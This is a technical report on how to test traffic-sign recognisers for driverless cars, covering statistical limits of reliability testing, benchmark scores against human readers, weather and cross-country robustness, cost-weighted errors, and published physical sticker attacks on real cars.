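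Stallkamp and colleagues found some evidence that errors cluster on individual signs. The winning program in their competition made about 68 errors, and more than 15 percent of them were on a single overexposed right-of-way sign. The average was 0.16 errors per sign, so ten or more on one sign would have been practically impossible if the errors had fallen at random. Users of the benchmark cannot easily check their own results for such clusters, because the organisers shuffled the test images to stop anyone inferring a sign's type from other pictures of it.

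The effect is worst for rare signs, where even a perfect score is almost no evidence about how the classifier will do on the next sign of that class. A class with 60 test images contains only two physical signs. If the classifier gets all 60 images right, the rule of three, which treats them as independent, gives an upper bound of 5 percent on its error rate. Counting the two signs as the independent successes, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78 percent, because a classifier that fails on 78 percent of such signs would still get both right 5 percent of the time.

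Even if the recogniser made no errors on the whole benchmark, the upper bound on its per-sign error rate would be 3/421, or 0.7 percent, which is about 36 times the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

### Errors that come in runs

Results on different signs can also be correlated, because signs passed on the same drive share weather, light and camera. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how a reliability claim changes when the assessor doubts that test results are independent. In their simple model, the probability of a failure depends on whether the previous result was a failure.

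Consider a recogniser that misreads 2 percent of signs, but in runs that average ten signs, for instance when heavy rain sets in. After a wrong reading, the next one is wrong with probability 0.9. To keep the overall rate at 2 percent, a new run must begin after only about one correct reading in 490. The recogniser then has a 72 percent chance of reading 150 signs in a row correctly, compared with 5 percent if its errors were independent. It would usually pass a test that requires 150 correct readings in a row, because the whole test would probably take place between two runs of errors.

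Salako and Zhao conclude that a test with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few. Isolated failures show that failures don't come in long runs, whereas a test with no failures leaves that possibility open. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system may gain nothing from testing, because a long test without failures can eventually increase the suspicion that results are correlated more than the belief that the system is reliable. In their model, assuming that failures are independent is not always too optimistic, but an assessor has to work out when it is.

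The practical remedy for a sign recogniser is to spread the test over many days, places and cars, because 15,000 signs from 500 drives are better evidence than 15,000 signs from ten drives.

### The limits of test driving

Under the rule of three, showing a very low error rate can take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gives the example of flight software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

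*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same difficulty in terms of prediction. If an observer knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a recogniser that has read 15,000 signs correctly has an even chance of reading the next 15,000 without an error. Likewise, a program would have to run for a billion hours without failing before the observer could give it an even chance of running for another billion.

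Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Less severe events are more frequent, so testing for them takes less driving. To show that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers on reported injuries, a company would have to drive them 3.9 million miles without one.

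These distances are hard to cover before a car goes on sale. Once it is on sale, a million cars each driving for an hour a day at 25 miles an hour would cover 275 million miles in 11 days, but their occupants and everyone around them would be taking part in the test.

A sign recogniser is easier to test than a whole car if a driver stays in charge. A target of one error in 5,000 signs is much less strict than 10⁻⁹, and testers can run recorded drives through the software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that such accelerated testing helps when a system's inputs arrive far apart in time. They also point out that testers must check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. For a recogniser, most of the work is finding 15,000 different signs and establishing what each one requires of the car. Driving a test car on a fixed route would not supply enough different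 signs, because it would pass the same ones every day.

Without a driver, the required test is again about as large as in the classic results. If a missed sign could kill someone, the aviation scale for a hazardous failure would make the target 10,000 times stricter, and the test would need 150 million independent signs. A thousand cars, each passing 20 new signs a day, would take about 20 years to collect them.

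### Starting from earlier evidence

One reply to these limits is that engineers already have evidence before they test a car, from simulations, design checks and the performance of similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with test results. The assessor starts by giving each possible failure rate a probability, and updates these probabilities as results come in. The starting probabilities are called the prior. A complete prior is hard to justify, because when failures are rare the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

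Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for less. Under their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε, together with a floor below which no real system can go. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the final claim. For a test without failures, the worst case is a system that either just meets the goal or is just worse than the limit p that the assessor wants to demonstrate. The required amount of testing is then

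n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

In their example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident beforehand needs 476 million miles.

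The same formula applies to signs. With an error-rate limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a goal 100 times lower, 90 percent prior confidence that the recogniser meets the goal reduces the test from 15,000 signs to about 3,800, while 10 percent confidence raises it to about 26,000.

The reduction in testing depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They cannot verify a neural network that reads signs this way.

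A company might point to its record instead. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects would give a probability of 90 percent. But "success" here means that each earlier recogniser met the goal of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and showing that for one recogniser takes about 1.5 million signs without an error. Long service in customers' cars might supply that many signs, but a new manufacturer would have no such record. A per-image accuracy of 98 percent is not evidence of an error rate of two in a million.

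Prior confidence can also increase the amount of driving required after a failure. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles for an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for one who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The conservative calculation allows for the possibility that the first assessor's confidence rested on the car being nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car would hardly ever cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car is worse. No amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

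### Weighting tests by expected use

Another reply is to make each test count for more. This begins with a description of how often the recogniser will meet each kind of input, which engineers call an operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define a classifier's unreliability as the probability that it misclassifies the next random input:

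λ = Σ (1 if the classifier gets input x wrong, otherwise 0) × (probability that x is the next input)

The sum is over all possible inputs, and becomes an integral when they vary continuously. A benchmark score estimates λ only if the benchmark contains the same mix of inputs as the recogniser meets on the road. Suppose a recogniser is right on 99 percent of signs by day and 89 percent at night. If one in ten test images was taken at night, the recogniser scores 98 percent. In a car that passes 40 percent of its signs at night, it is right only 95 percent of the time.

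Nobody can test every possible image, so Dong and colleagues examine small regions around known images. For each region, they estimate what share of slightly altered images the classifier gets wrong, then weight that share by how likely the car is to meet an image from the region. This uses more information than a plain count of errors, because a classifier scores worse if it is right about an image but wrong about many slightly altered versions of it.

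The method assumes that the data used to estimate the profile represent real operation. It also assumes that all images within a region have the same correct label, which the researchers justify with an earlier finding that images of different classes lie well apart in common image datasets. Successive inputs must be independent, so several images of the same sign are a problem here, as they are in a simple count. Estimating a probability for every region is also hard when each image consists of thousands of pixel values.

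Testers can also use the profile to concentrate on difficult cases. Suppose a recogniser makes errors only when the car faces a low sun, and 1 percent of signs appear in that light. An overall error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ then means that it misreads 2 percent of the low-sun signs. By the rule of three, testers can show that the rate is no higher than this with 150 low-sun signs read without an error, instead of 15,000 signs of all kinds.

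If errors can also occur outside low sun, testers have to sample the other 99 percent of signs as well. Importance sampling does this by testing difficult cases more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If low-sun signs make up 1 percent of signs on the road but half of the test, each error on one of them is given a weight of 0.02 (1 percent divided by 50 percent), and each error on any other sign a weight of 1.98. The estimate is right on average, but one error in ordinary light counts as much as 99 errors in low sun. The method therefore saves effort when testers know where the errors are, but can make the estimate less precise when they don't. Dong and colleagues cite two groups, Li and colleagues and Guerriero and colleagues, who used information about the network itself to choose test images in related ways.

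A carmaker can simulate as many difficult cases as it needs. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. But a test on 15,000 simulated signs without an error gives an upper bound on the error rate only for simulated signs. To apply that bound to the road, the carmaker must show that the recogniser makes the same mistakes on simulated dirt, glare and blur as on the real thing, which again requires a set of real signs.

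### When the software changes

All these calculations describe one fixed version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a reliability claim about a driverless car must be supported by tests of the same software version, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. The same applies to a retrained recogniser, which may correct its old errors and make new ones on signs that its predecessor read correctly.

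Engineers sometimes try to avoid a full retest by extending the trend from earlier versions, a method called reliability growth modelling. It works for modest targets, but very low ones require a much longer extrapolation. Butler and Finelli give the example of a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six corrected versions. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that most such models assume every repair works, or average out the effects of bad repairs, although a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit.

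In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo data on how often human drivers took over from the software. They consider the models' forecasts useful for planning tests but warn that fewer takeovers do not necessarily mean a safer car.

Old test results keep some value if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. In the example with 69 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99 percent sure of this needs about 19 million further miles without a death. One who is 80 percent sure needs about 170 million, more than twice the original test, because the assessor had strong independent evidence for the old version and has only a comparison for the new one. By the same calculation, a recogniser that needed 3,800 signs at first would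 need about 1,000 more after an update if the assessor is 99 percent sure, and more than 9,000 if the assessor is 80 percent sure.

A sign recogniser is easier to retest than a complete driverless car, whose decisions change what it meets next. Developers can replay old recordings through the new version and compare its readings with the old version's, sign by sign, provided they have not used those recordings to correct the software. If they have retrained the network on the signs it misread, a perfect score on those signs shows only that it has learned them, and the next test needs 15,000 new signs.

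## What benchmark tests of sign recognition measured

Published accuracy figures for sign recognisers usually come from benchmarks, public sets of labelled images on which any team can test its software. The claim that computers read traffic signs better than people dates back to a 2011 competition and is based mainly on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), whose test set contains images of 421 physical signs.

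### Building the German benchmark

Before the competition, most teams tested their programs on their own unpublished images, so nobody could compare the results. Stallkamp and colleagues list scores between about 85 and 97 percent from earlier studies. For two of these studies, they could not tell whether pictures of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and test data. If they did, a program could score well by remembering a particular sign and its background.

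To create a common test, the researchers filmed German roads from a car for about ten hours in daylight. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 signs in 70 classes. They discarded signs with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign, spaced evenly over the car's approach. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes. Each image is cropped to one sign with a narrow margin, and the smallest are 15 pixels wide.

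Teams could use three quarters of the images to train and tune their programs, and the organisers kept the rest for the test. The organisers divided the images at random but put all 30 images of each individual sign in the same part, so no sign in the test had appeared in training.

### The human score

The organisers measured human performance on the same test images in two experiments. In the first, they divided the images among 32 people, about 400 each. Participants saw each image in its original form, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast, then clicked on one of the 43 classes. Together they labelled 98.84 percent of the images correctly.

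Some participants may have received harder images than others, so for the second experiment the organisers gave eight people the same 500 images. The best of them then labelled the entire test set over several sessions and scored 99.22 percent.

The winning program scored 99.46 percent. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, describe it as a committee of 25 neural networks. They trained the networks on differently processed versions of the images, for instance with adjusted contrast, and averaged their predictions. The committee made 68 errors, compared with about 99 for the best person and about 147 for the group of 32. The paper's claim that the method "outperforms humans by a factor of two" is true of the group average but not of the best individual. The committee's lead over that individual was statistically significant,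 though the test treated images of the same sign as independent.

No other program in the comparison beat the average person. The second-best network scored 98.31 percent, close to this report's hypothetical recogniser, and made about 213 errors. A linear classifier, which is much simpler and needs far less computation, scored 95.68 percent.

"Better than human" therefore meant that one program labelled more isolated crops correctly than the best of eight volunteers. The experiment could not have shown that the program would read signs better than a driver, because the organisers marked all answers against labels from people who had looked at the original camera images, with the rest of the scene in view.

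Accuracy also depended on image size. The best person's errors were all on signs 45 pixels or smaller, which were mostly distant. A driver who cannot read a distant sign can usually read it a moment later. The programs' accuracy fell again on the largest images, possibly because nearby signs blur as the car passes them.

Later programs make almost no errors on the benchmark. The top entry in GTSRB's *Results*, the official leaderboard, scores 99.71 percent, or about 37 errors. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence* (2025) reports 100 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, assuming another program has already located the sign. A 98 percent score on these images was below human level in 2011 and is unremarkable today.

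### Which signs people and programs confused

The organisers also sorted the 43 classes into six groups of similar signs and calculated the percentage of correct labels in each.

| Group of signs | Winning committee | Best person | Average person | Second-best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 | 98.61 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 | 99.87 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 | 94.44 |
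| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 | 97.18 |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 | 98.03 |
| Signs with a unique shape | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.63 |
| All signs | 99.46 | 99.22 | 98.84 | 98.31 |

People had most trouble with speed limits, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the best person's errors. They could not tell the digits apart in small images. Speed limits make up about a third of the benchmark. The best person misread about 70 of them and the committee about 22, a considerably larger advantage for the committee than in the overall score.

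Most of the remaining human errors were on danger signs, whose small black icons can look alike at low resolution. Typical mistakes were confusing the exclamation mark of the general danger sign with the traffic-light sign, or a winding road with a leaping deer. Unlike people, the committee also made errors on signs with a unique shape.

The second-best network was 98.31 percent accurate overall, but it misread about one in 18 of the signs that end a restriction. A car that relied on it might keep to a limit long after it had ended.

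### What the German task leaves out

Because every image is a crop around one sign, the score does not cover missed signs, false detections or signs that do not apply to the car. Every sign also belongs to one of the 43 classes. The organisers discarded another 27 classes, although a car will pass such signs on the road.

All the signs are German, and there are no night images. In one respect the task is harder than recognising signs while driving, because the test images are shuffled and a program cannot combine several views of the same sign as a car can.

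### Finding signs in whole scenes

The same research group added the missing search step in 2013 with the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark. It has 900 full camera images, each with zero to six signs, and 300 of the images are for testing. Detection tests need two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real signs that the program reports, so a program with 91 percent recall misses 9 percent of the signs. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, so every false detection lowers it.

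Three teams achieved perfect results in at least one of the benchmark's three categories: prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs. But their programs only had to find the signs in a category, not read them. A detector that finds every round sign with a red border gets a perfect score even if it can't distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues wrote in *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* that both German benchmarks were "not representative of that encountered in real tasks". They built a larger one, Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, from street-level photographs of five Chinese cities. It has 100,000 images, and 10,000 of them contain a total of 30,000 signs. A typical sign fills about 0.2 percent of an image, and the program must find and classify it.

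The researchers' network had a recall of 91 percent and a precision of 88 percent, at a time when the best programs scored 99.67 percent on cropped images of German signs. The network's results cover only the 45 classes with at least 100 examples. Recall was 98 percent for 100 km/h limits but 45 percent for a catch-all class of objects that resemble warning signs. Recall was 87 percent for signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The detector in *YOLO-LLTS* (2025) found only 64.4 percent of the signs in an artificially darkened version of the images.

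Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of their network that only locates signs. It made no false detections in the 90,000 images without signs, but 16 percent of its detections in images with signs were false. Testing it only on images without signs would have missed these errors.

Recent papers mostly report mean average precision. A detector assigns a confidence to each detection, and with a lower confidence threshold it finds more signs but also makes more false detections. Average precision summarises precision for one class across all thresholds, and mean average precision is the mean of these values over all classes, with a maximum of 1. A score of 0.84 therefore does not mean that the program reads 84 percent of signs correctly.

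*Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (Maruf, Sadaf and colleagues, 2026) compared five small detectors designed for speed on three benchmarks, training them separately for each. The best score was 0.84 on an extended version of the German detection benchmark with four broad groups of signs, 0.804 on a Chinese benchmark with three groups, and 0.747 on a Bangladeshi benchmark with 15 classes and many hidden or blurred signs. Larger systems may do better.

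Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the benchmark has the same name. *TS-YOLO* reports a score of 0.984 on the Chinese benchmark, while the best detector tested by Maruf and colleagues scored 0.804, although both papers used the same measure and detectors from the same family. The gap is far larger than the differences between the five detectors, so it probably reflects how the teams prepared the data or trained the detectors. A carmaker comparing suppliers should itself test all their recognisers on the same images.

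None of these detection benchmarks tests whether a sign applies to the car either.

### More kinds of sign

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 networks on a longer list of classes. Its dataset, TS-1M, combines public collections from around the world into more than a million crops in 454 classes. ResNet-50, the design reported to score 100 percent on German crops, scored 92.6 percent. The best result in the main comparison was 95.33 percent, from CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions. In a separate experiment, a larger model scored 96.98 percent when the researchers added descriptions of each sign's meaning and usual surroundings.

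Results were worse for rare signs. On classes with fewer than 40 test images, ResNet-50 was right 83.81 percent of the time and CLIP 92.91 percent.

Even these figures may be too high, because some networks may have been trained on other photographs of the signs in the test data. Zhao, Qi and colleagues kept each original image and its edited copies together in either the training or the test data. They do not mention doing the same for different photographs of one physical sign, as the German organisers did.

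### Crossing a border

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested how much a change of country matters when only the drawing on the sign differs. They digitally replaced the drawings in 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways with those of 24 classes, such as "no overtaking" and "pedestrian crossing". They made three versions of each picture, with the current Austrian drawing, the current German one and a proposed new Austrian one. They then reduced the resolution and added defects such as noise, blur or rain, identically in all three versions.

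They trained networks on one design and tested them on the others. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over three runs.

| Design used for training | Current Austrian test signs | Current German test signs | New Austrian test signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89 | 83.94 | 80.18 |
| Current German | 82.03 | 98.85 | 77.35 |
| New Austrian | not tested | 75.33 | 98.68 |

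A network that misread about one in 90 signs from the country it was trained on misread about one in six from a neighbouring country. No sign design was harder to learn than the others. The networks failed because the drawings differed from those they had learned, although a person who knows one country's signs will usually understand the other's at once.

When networks trained on German signs read Austrian ones, the worst four of the 24 classes accounted for about 61 percent of all errors. The networks recognised the Austrian sign for lorries with trailers in only 1.13 percent of images, and usually took it for the sign for lorries. The German drawing shows the whole lorry and the Austrian one only part of it, which may explain the mistake. A carmaker that looked only at the average accuracy of 82 percent might miss that the networks almost never recognised this sign.

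These figures do not predict how a commercial system would perform at the border. The images are artificial, and Maletzky and colleagues deliberately trained each network on a single design, whereas manufacturers normally train on signs from many countries. Four of the 24 classes do not exist in Germany, so the researchers made up or borrowed drawings for them.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues used real photographs and tested networks on each country's signs after training them only on images from other countries. On the German benchmark, the best network scored 94.97 percent. Varied training data seem to prevent most of the loss that the Austrian researchers found, but the error rate of 5 percent is still about ten times that of the 2011 committee, which had trained on German signs. This may be partly because the newer networks had to choose among 454 classes instead of 43. Scores also varied between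 networks, from 84.61 to 97.19 percent on Polish signs.

### When 98 percent is more dangerous than 97 percent

The German organisers counted every error equally, reasoning that every sign is equally important. The Austrian researchers did the same and described it as common practice. Testers who want to weight errors by their danger, as Gao and colleagues did, need to know which sign the recogniser mistook for which.

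A confusion matrix contains this information. It has a row for each true class and a column for each label that the recogniser can give. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and recogniser A produces this matrix:

| True sign | Read as 30 | Read as 80 | Read as winding road | Read as deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 30 | 185 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 80 | 3 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding road | 0 | 0 | 299 | 1 |
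| Deer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 299 |

The correct readings are on the diagonal and add up to 980, so A is 98 percent accurate. Dividing each diagonal entry by its row total gives the result for each class. The lowest is 92.5 percent, for the limit of 30, which protects people in residential streets. The result is 98.5 percent for the limit of 80 and 99.7 percent for each warning sign.

Recogniser B is 97 percent accurate on the same images, but most of its errors are confusions between the two warning signs. Testers can compare the recognisers by assigning penalty points to each kind of error. In this example, reading 30 as 80 gets 100 points because it could send a car down a residential street 50 km/h too fast. Reading 80 as 30 gets 10 because it may make the car brake for no reason. Confusing the two warning signs gets 1 because both mean that the driver should take care.

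| Error | Cost of each | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 read as 80 | 100 | 15 | 1 |
| 80 read as 30 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Winding road and deer confused | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| All errors | | 20 | 30 |
| Total cost | | 1,532 | 156 |

Recogniser A makes a third fewer errors, but its total penalty is almost ten times as high. This ratio depends on the points assigned to each error, but the ranking is much less sensitive to them. If the other penalties stay the same, A is worse whenever reading 30 as 80 is given more than about 1.7 points, so testers only have to agree that this error is about twice as bad as mistaking a deer sign for a winding-road sign.

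The ranking does depend on which signs the car meets. The cost to expect per sign is

expected cost = Σ (share of class i on the road) × (probability of reading i as j) × (cost of reading i as j)

where the sum covers every pair of a true class i and a wrong label j. On roads where 40 percent of signs are limits of 80 and the rest are the two warnings in equal numbers, this gives about 0.06 points per sign for A and 0.09 for B. Recogniser A is the better choice there, since it never meets the sign that it reads badly. In a town with many 30 limits, it is the worse one.

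Penalties for different errors can also change what a recogniser reports. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for reading a limit of 30 as 80, and 10 points for reading 80 as 30. If the recogniser gives a probability of 60 percent to 80 and 40 percent to 30, then 80 is more likely, but reporting it has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 100 = 40, compared with 0.6 × 10 = 6 for reporting 30. Reporting the limit with the lower expected penalty could correct some real mistakes, because the right answer was the second choice in over 80 percent of the errors made by the committee of Cireşan and colleagues. However, this rule requires realistic probabilities, and it makes the car slow down more often for limits that do not exist.

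## Bad weather, altered signs and mathematical proofs of robustness

A recogniser that classifies 98 percent of clear images correctly may do much worse on a wet evening. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show how much worse, because their difficult images differ from the easy ones in several ways at once. A blurred sign may also be farther away, or of a rarer type. Some researchers have therefore degraded clear images one defect at a time. Others have studied the effect of altering the sign itself, or have tried to prove mathematically that no small change to an image can alter a network's classification.

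### Adding rain, blur and dirt to clear images

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) cropped images of 14 types of sign from Belgian road videos and from scenes made with a video-game engine. They used video-effects software to add 12 defects, such as rain, snow, haze, blur, darkness and dirt on the lens, each at five levels of severity. They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clear images of real signs, then tested them on 3,334 images for each defect at each level, about 200,000 in all.

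At the highest severity level, blur and overexposure each reduced the accuracy of every classifier by at least 27 percent. A video-encoding fault that shifts parts of the picture reduced it by at least 46 percent. Darkening reduced it by only a few percent, because the software evened out the brightness before classifying the image. More dirt on the lens did not always make the results worse, because the new patches often did not cover the sign.

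Training on degraded images helped little, if at all. Adding degraded copies of signs already in the training data lowered average accuracy by 0.45 percent. Adding degraded images of simulated signs, which the classifiers had not seen before, improved accuracy in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and defect, but the average gain was less than 3 percent for every classifier.

*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) applied the same defects to 49 whole road videos, in which software had to find the signs as well as classify them. It tested the two best programs from a 2017 competition. On average, severe conditions reduced recall, the share of signs found, by 68 percent and precision by 29 percent, but the reductions differed greatly between the two programs.

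| Condition | Recall of first program | Recall of second program |
|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Rain | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Snow | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Haze | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Dirty lens | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Darkness | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Colour removed | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The first program lost nearly all its performance in rain and haze. The second barely changed in most conditions, but it had found only 7 percent of the signs in clear video. A small loss indicates a good recogniser only if the starting figure is also high. Both programs are weak by current standards, so these results do not predict how much a modern system would lose, but they show that the same defect can disable one program and barely affect another. Evidently, only the first relied on colour. A carmaker has to test its own recogniser, because results for someone else's may not carry over.

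Real differences in light can be as damaging as simulated ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with dark and bright photographs of the ten most common sign types in the German benchmark. Ordinary classifiers were only about 50 percent accurate when the brightness changed. Training them on images that a second network had realistically brightened raised their accuracy by 10 to 20 percent.

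In bad weather, a network's calibration matters as well as its accuracy. Calibration is how well the network's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) measures both, using the simulated snow and rain from the 2017 dataset. If a network is right 60 percent of the time in heavy snow and reports 60 percent confidence, a runtime monitor can discard its readings, but if it reports 99 percent, the monitor has no indication that they are unreliable.

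### Driving in real weather

In road tests, by contrast, Lazar and colleagues found that a system combining a camera with a laser scanner missed 0.52 percent of signs in clear weather, 0.34 percent in moderate rain, 0.27 percent in heavy snow and 0.72 percent in fog, the worst condition.

The researchers attribute the good results in rain and snow to slower driving, which gives the software more images of each sign, as it does on urban roads. The simulated tests measure how well software handles images of a given quality, whereas the road figures also include the effect of the driver's response to the weather. Both sets of results can be correct, since each image may be harder to read in the rain while fewer signs go unread overall.

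This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because people may also choose different roads in snow. Extra images do not help when snow covers a sign completely. If the explanation is right, the low miss rate in rain depends on the driver slowing down, and a driverless car would have to slow down itself to get the same benefit.

### What a person can still see

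Temel and colleagues set their severity levels by eye. Level 1 was meant to leave the visibility of signs unaffected, and level 5 to make small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. According to *DFR-TSD* (2020), the strongest simulated snow removes almost all of a sign's shape and colour. A recogniser that fails on such an image may do no worse than a person. To decide which failures count against the software, testers need to know how degraded an image can be before people can no longer recognise the sign.

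*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets out a requirement that a computer can check. A change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions should not affect the software's either.

They first needed a common scale for different kinds of change, since a certain amount of blur has no obvious equivalent in frost. They used an existing measure of image quality, visual information fidelity, which is 1 when a picture has lost nothing. Their "visual change" is

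visual change = 1 − visual information fidelity

and counts as zero if the change is invisible to people or improves the picture.

About 2,000 people looked at original and altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, brightness and blur, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each kind. Five people judged each picture. The researchers sorted the altered pictures by visual change and used a statistical test to find the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For frost this point was 0.84, so software must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures with a visual change up to that value as on the originals.

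A second requirement is that the software keep giving the same answers as the picture degrades. Engineers can check this without knowing the correct labels, so they can use any recordings they have.

None of the 13 image networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. The networks lost about half a percentage point of accuracy or less on high-resolution pictures, but up to 8 points on low-resolution ones. One network ranked first of seven on an existing benchmark of compressed pictures but fifth under the human-based requirement, because the benchmark consists mostly of mild changes.

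ResNet-50's failure to meet the requirement means only that the test could not rule out a loss of accuracy from random noise, not that noise makes the network worse. Noise reduced accuracy by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper end of the confidence interval is therefore 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points, and the network could pass only if this were zero or less. A network that was exactly as accurate on noisy pictures as on clear ones would still fail this test 95 percent of the time. A practical requirement would allow a small loss, such as one point, and use enough images to detect a larger one.

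The requirement is also relative, so a recogniser that reads 60 percent of clear signs and 60 percent of hazy ones satisfies it. A carmaker therefore needs a separate minimum accuracy on clear images.

Someone would have to repeat the experiment with traffic signs, because the thresholds apply only to the task and the kind of picture that people saw. The thresholds would probably differ between signs, since people in the German benchmark had far more trouble with the digits on small speed-limit signs than with signs of a unique shape. The 200-millisecond time limit matters too, because a driver can look at a sign for longer. Dirt on the camera lens does not affect the driver's view, so software that fails only on pictures that people cannot read either may still miss signs that the driver sees easily.

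### Altered signs in the laboratory and on the road

Unlike weather, people can deliberately target a network's weaknesses. A small alteration may make a network miss or misread a sign that is still clear to a driver. In 2018 researchers showed this on real signs with printed stickers, in an experiment called RP2. When others later repeated it, the alteration hid signs from the network it was designed for in 60.5 percent of cases, close to the 63.5 percent originally reported. On other networks the reported rate was 18.9 percent.

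*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recogniser under real driving conditions. That result concerned one system, and it remained unclear whether cars in general were vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars from popular American-market brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They reproduced three published methods of hiding signs, including the one from 2018, and adapted each one separately to two publicly available detectors, which gave six altered versions of each sign. One car recognises both stop signs and speed limits and the other three recognise only one of them, so there were 30 combinations of car and altered sign. The researchers made three test drives for each.

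| Car | Sign | Altered versions that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for the alterations on unfamiliar networks. But the other two combinations worked in all three runs, and one of them used the 2018 method.

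Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the alteration has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of approaches.

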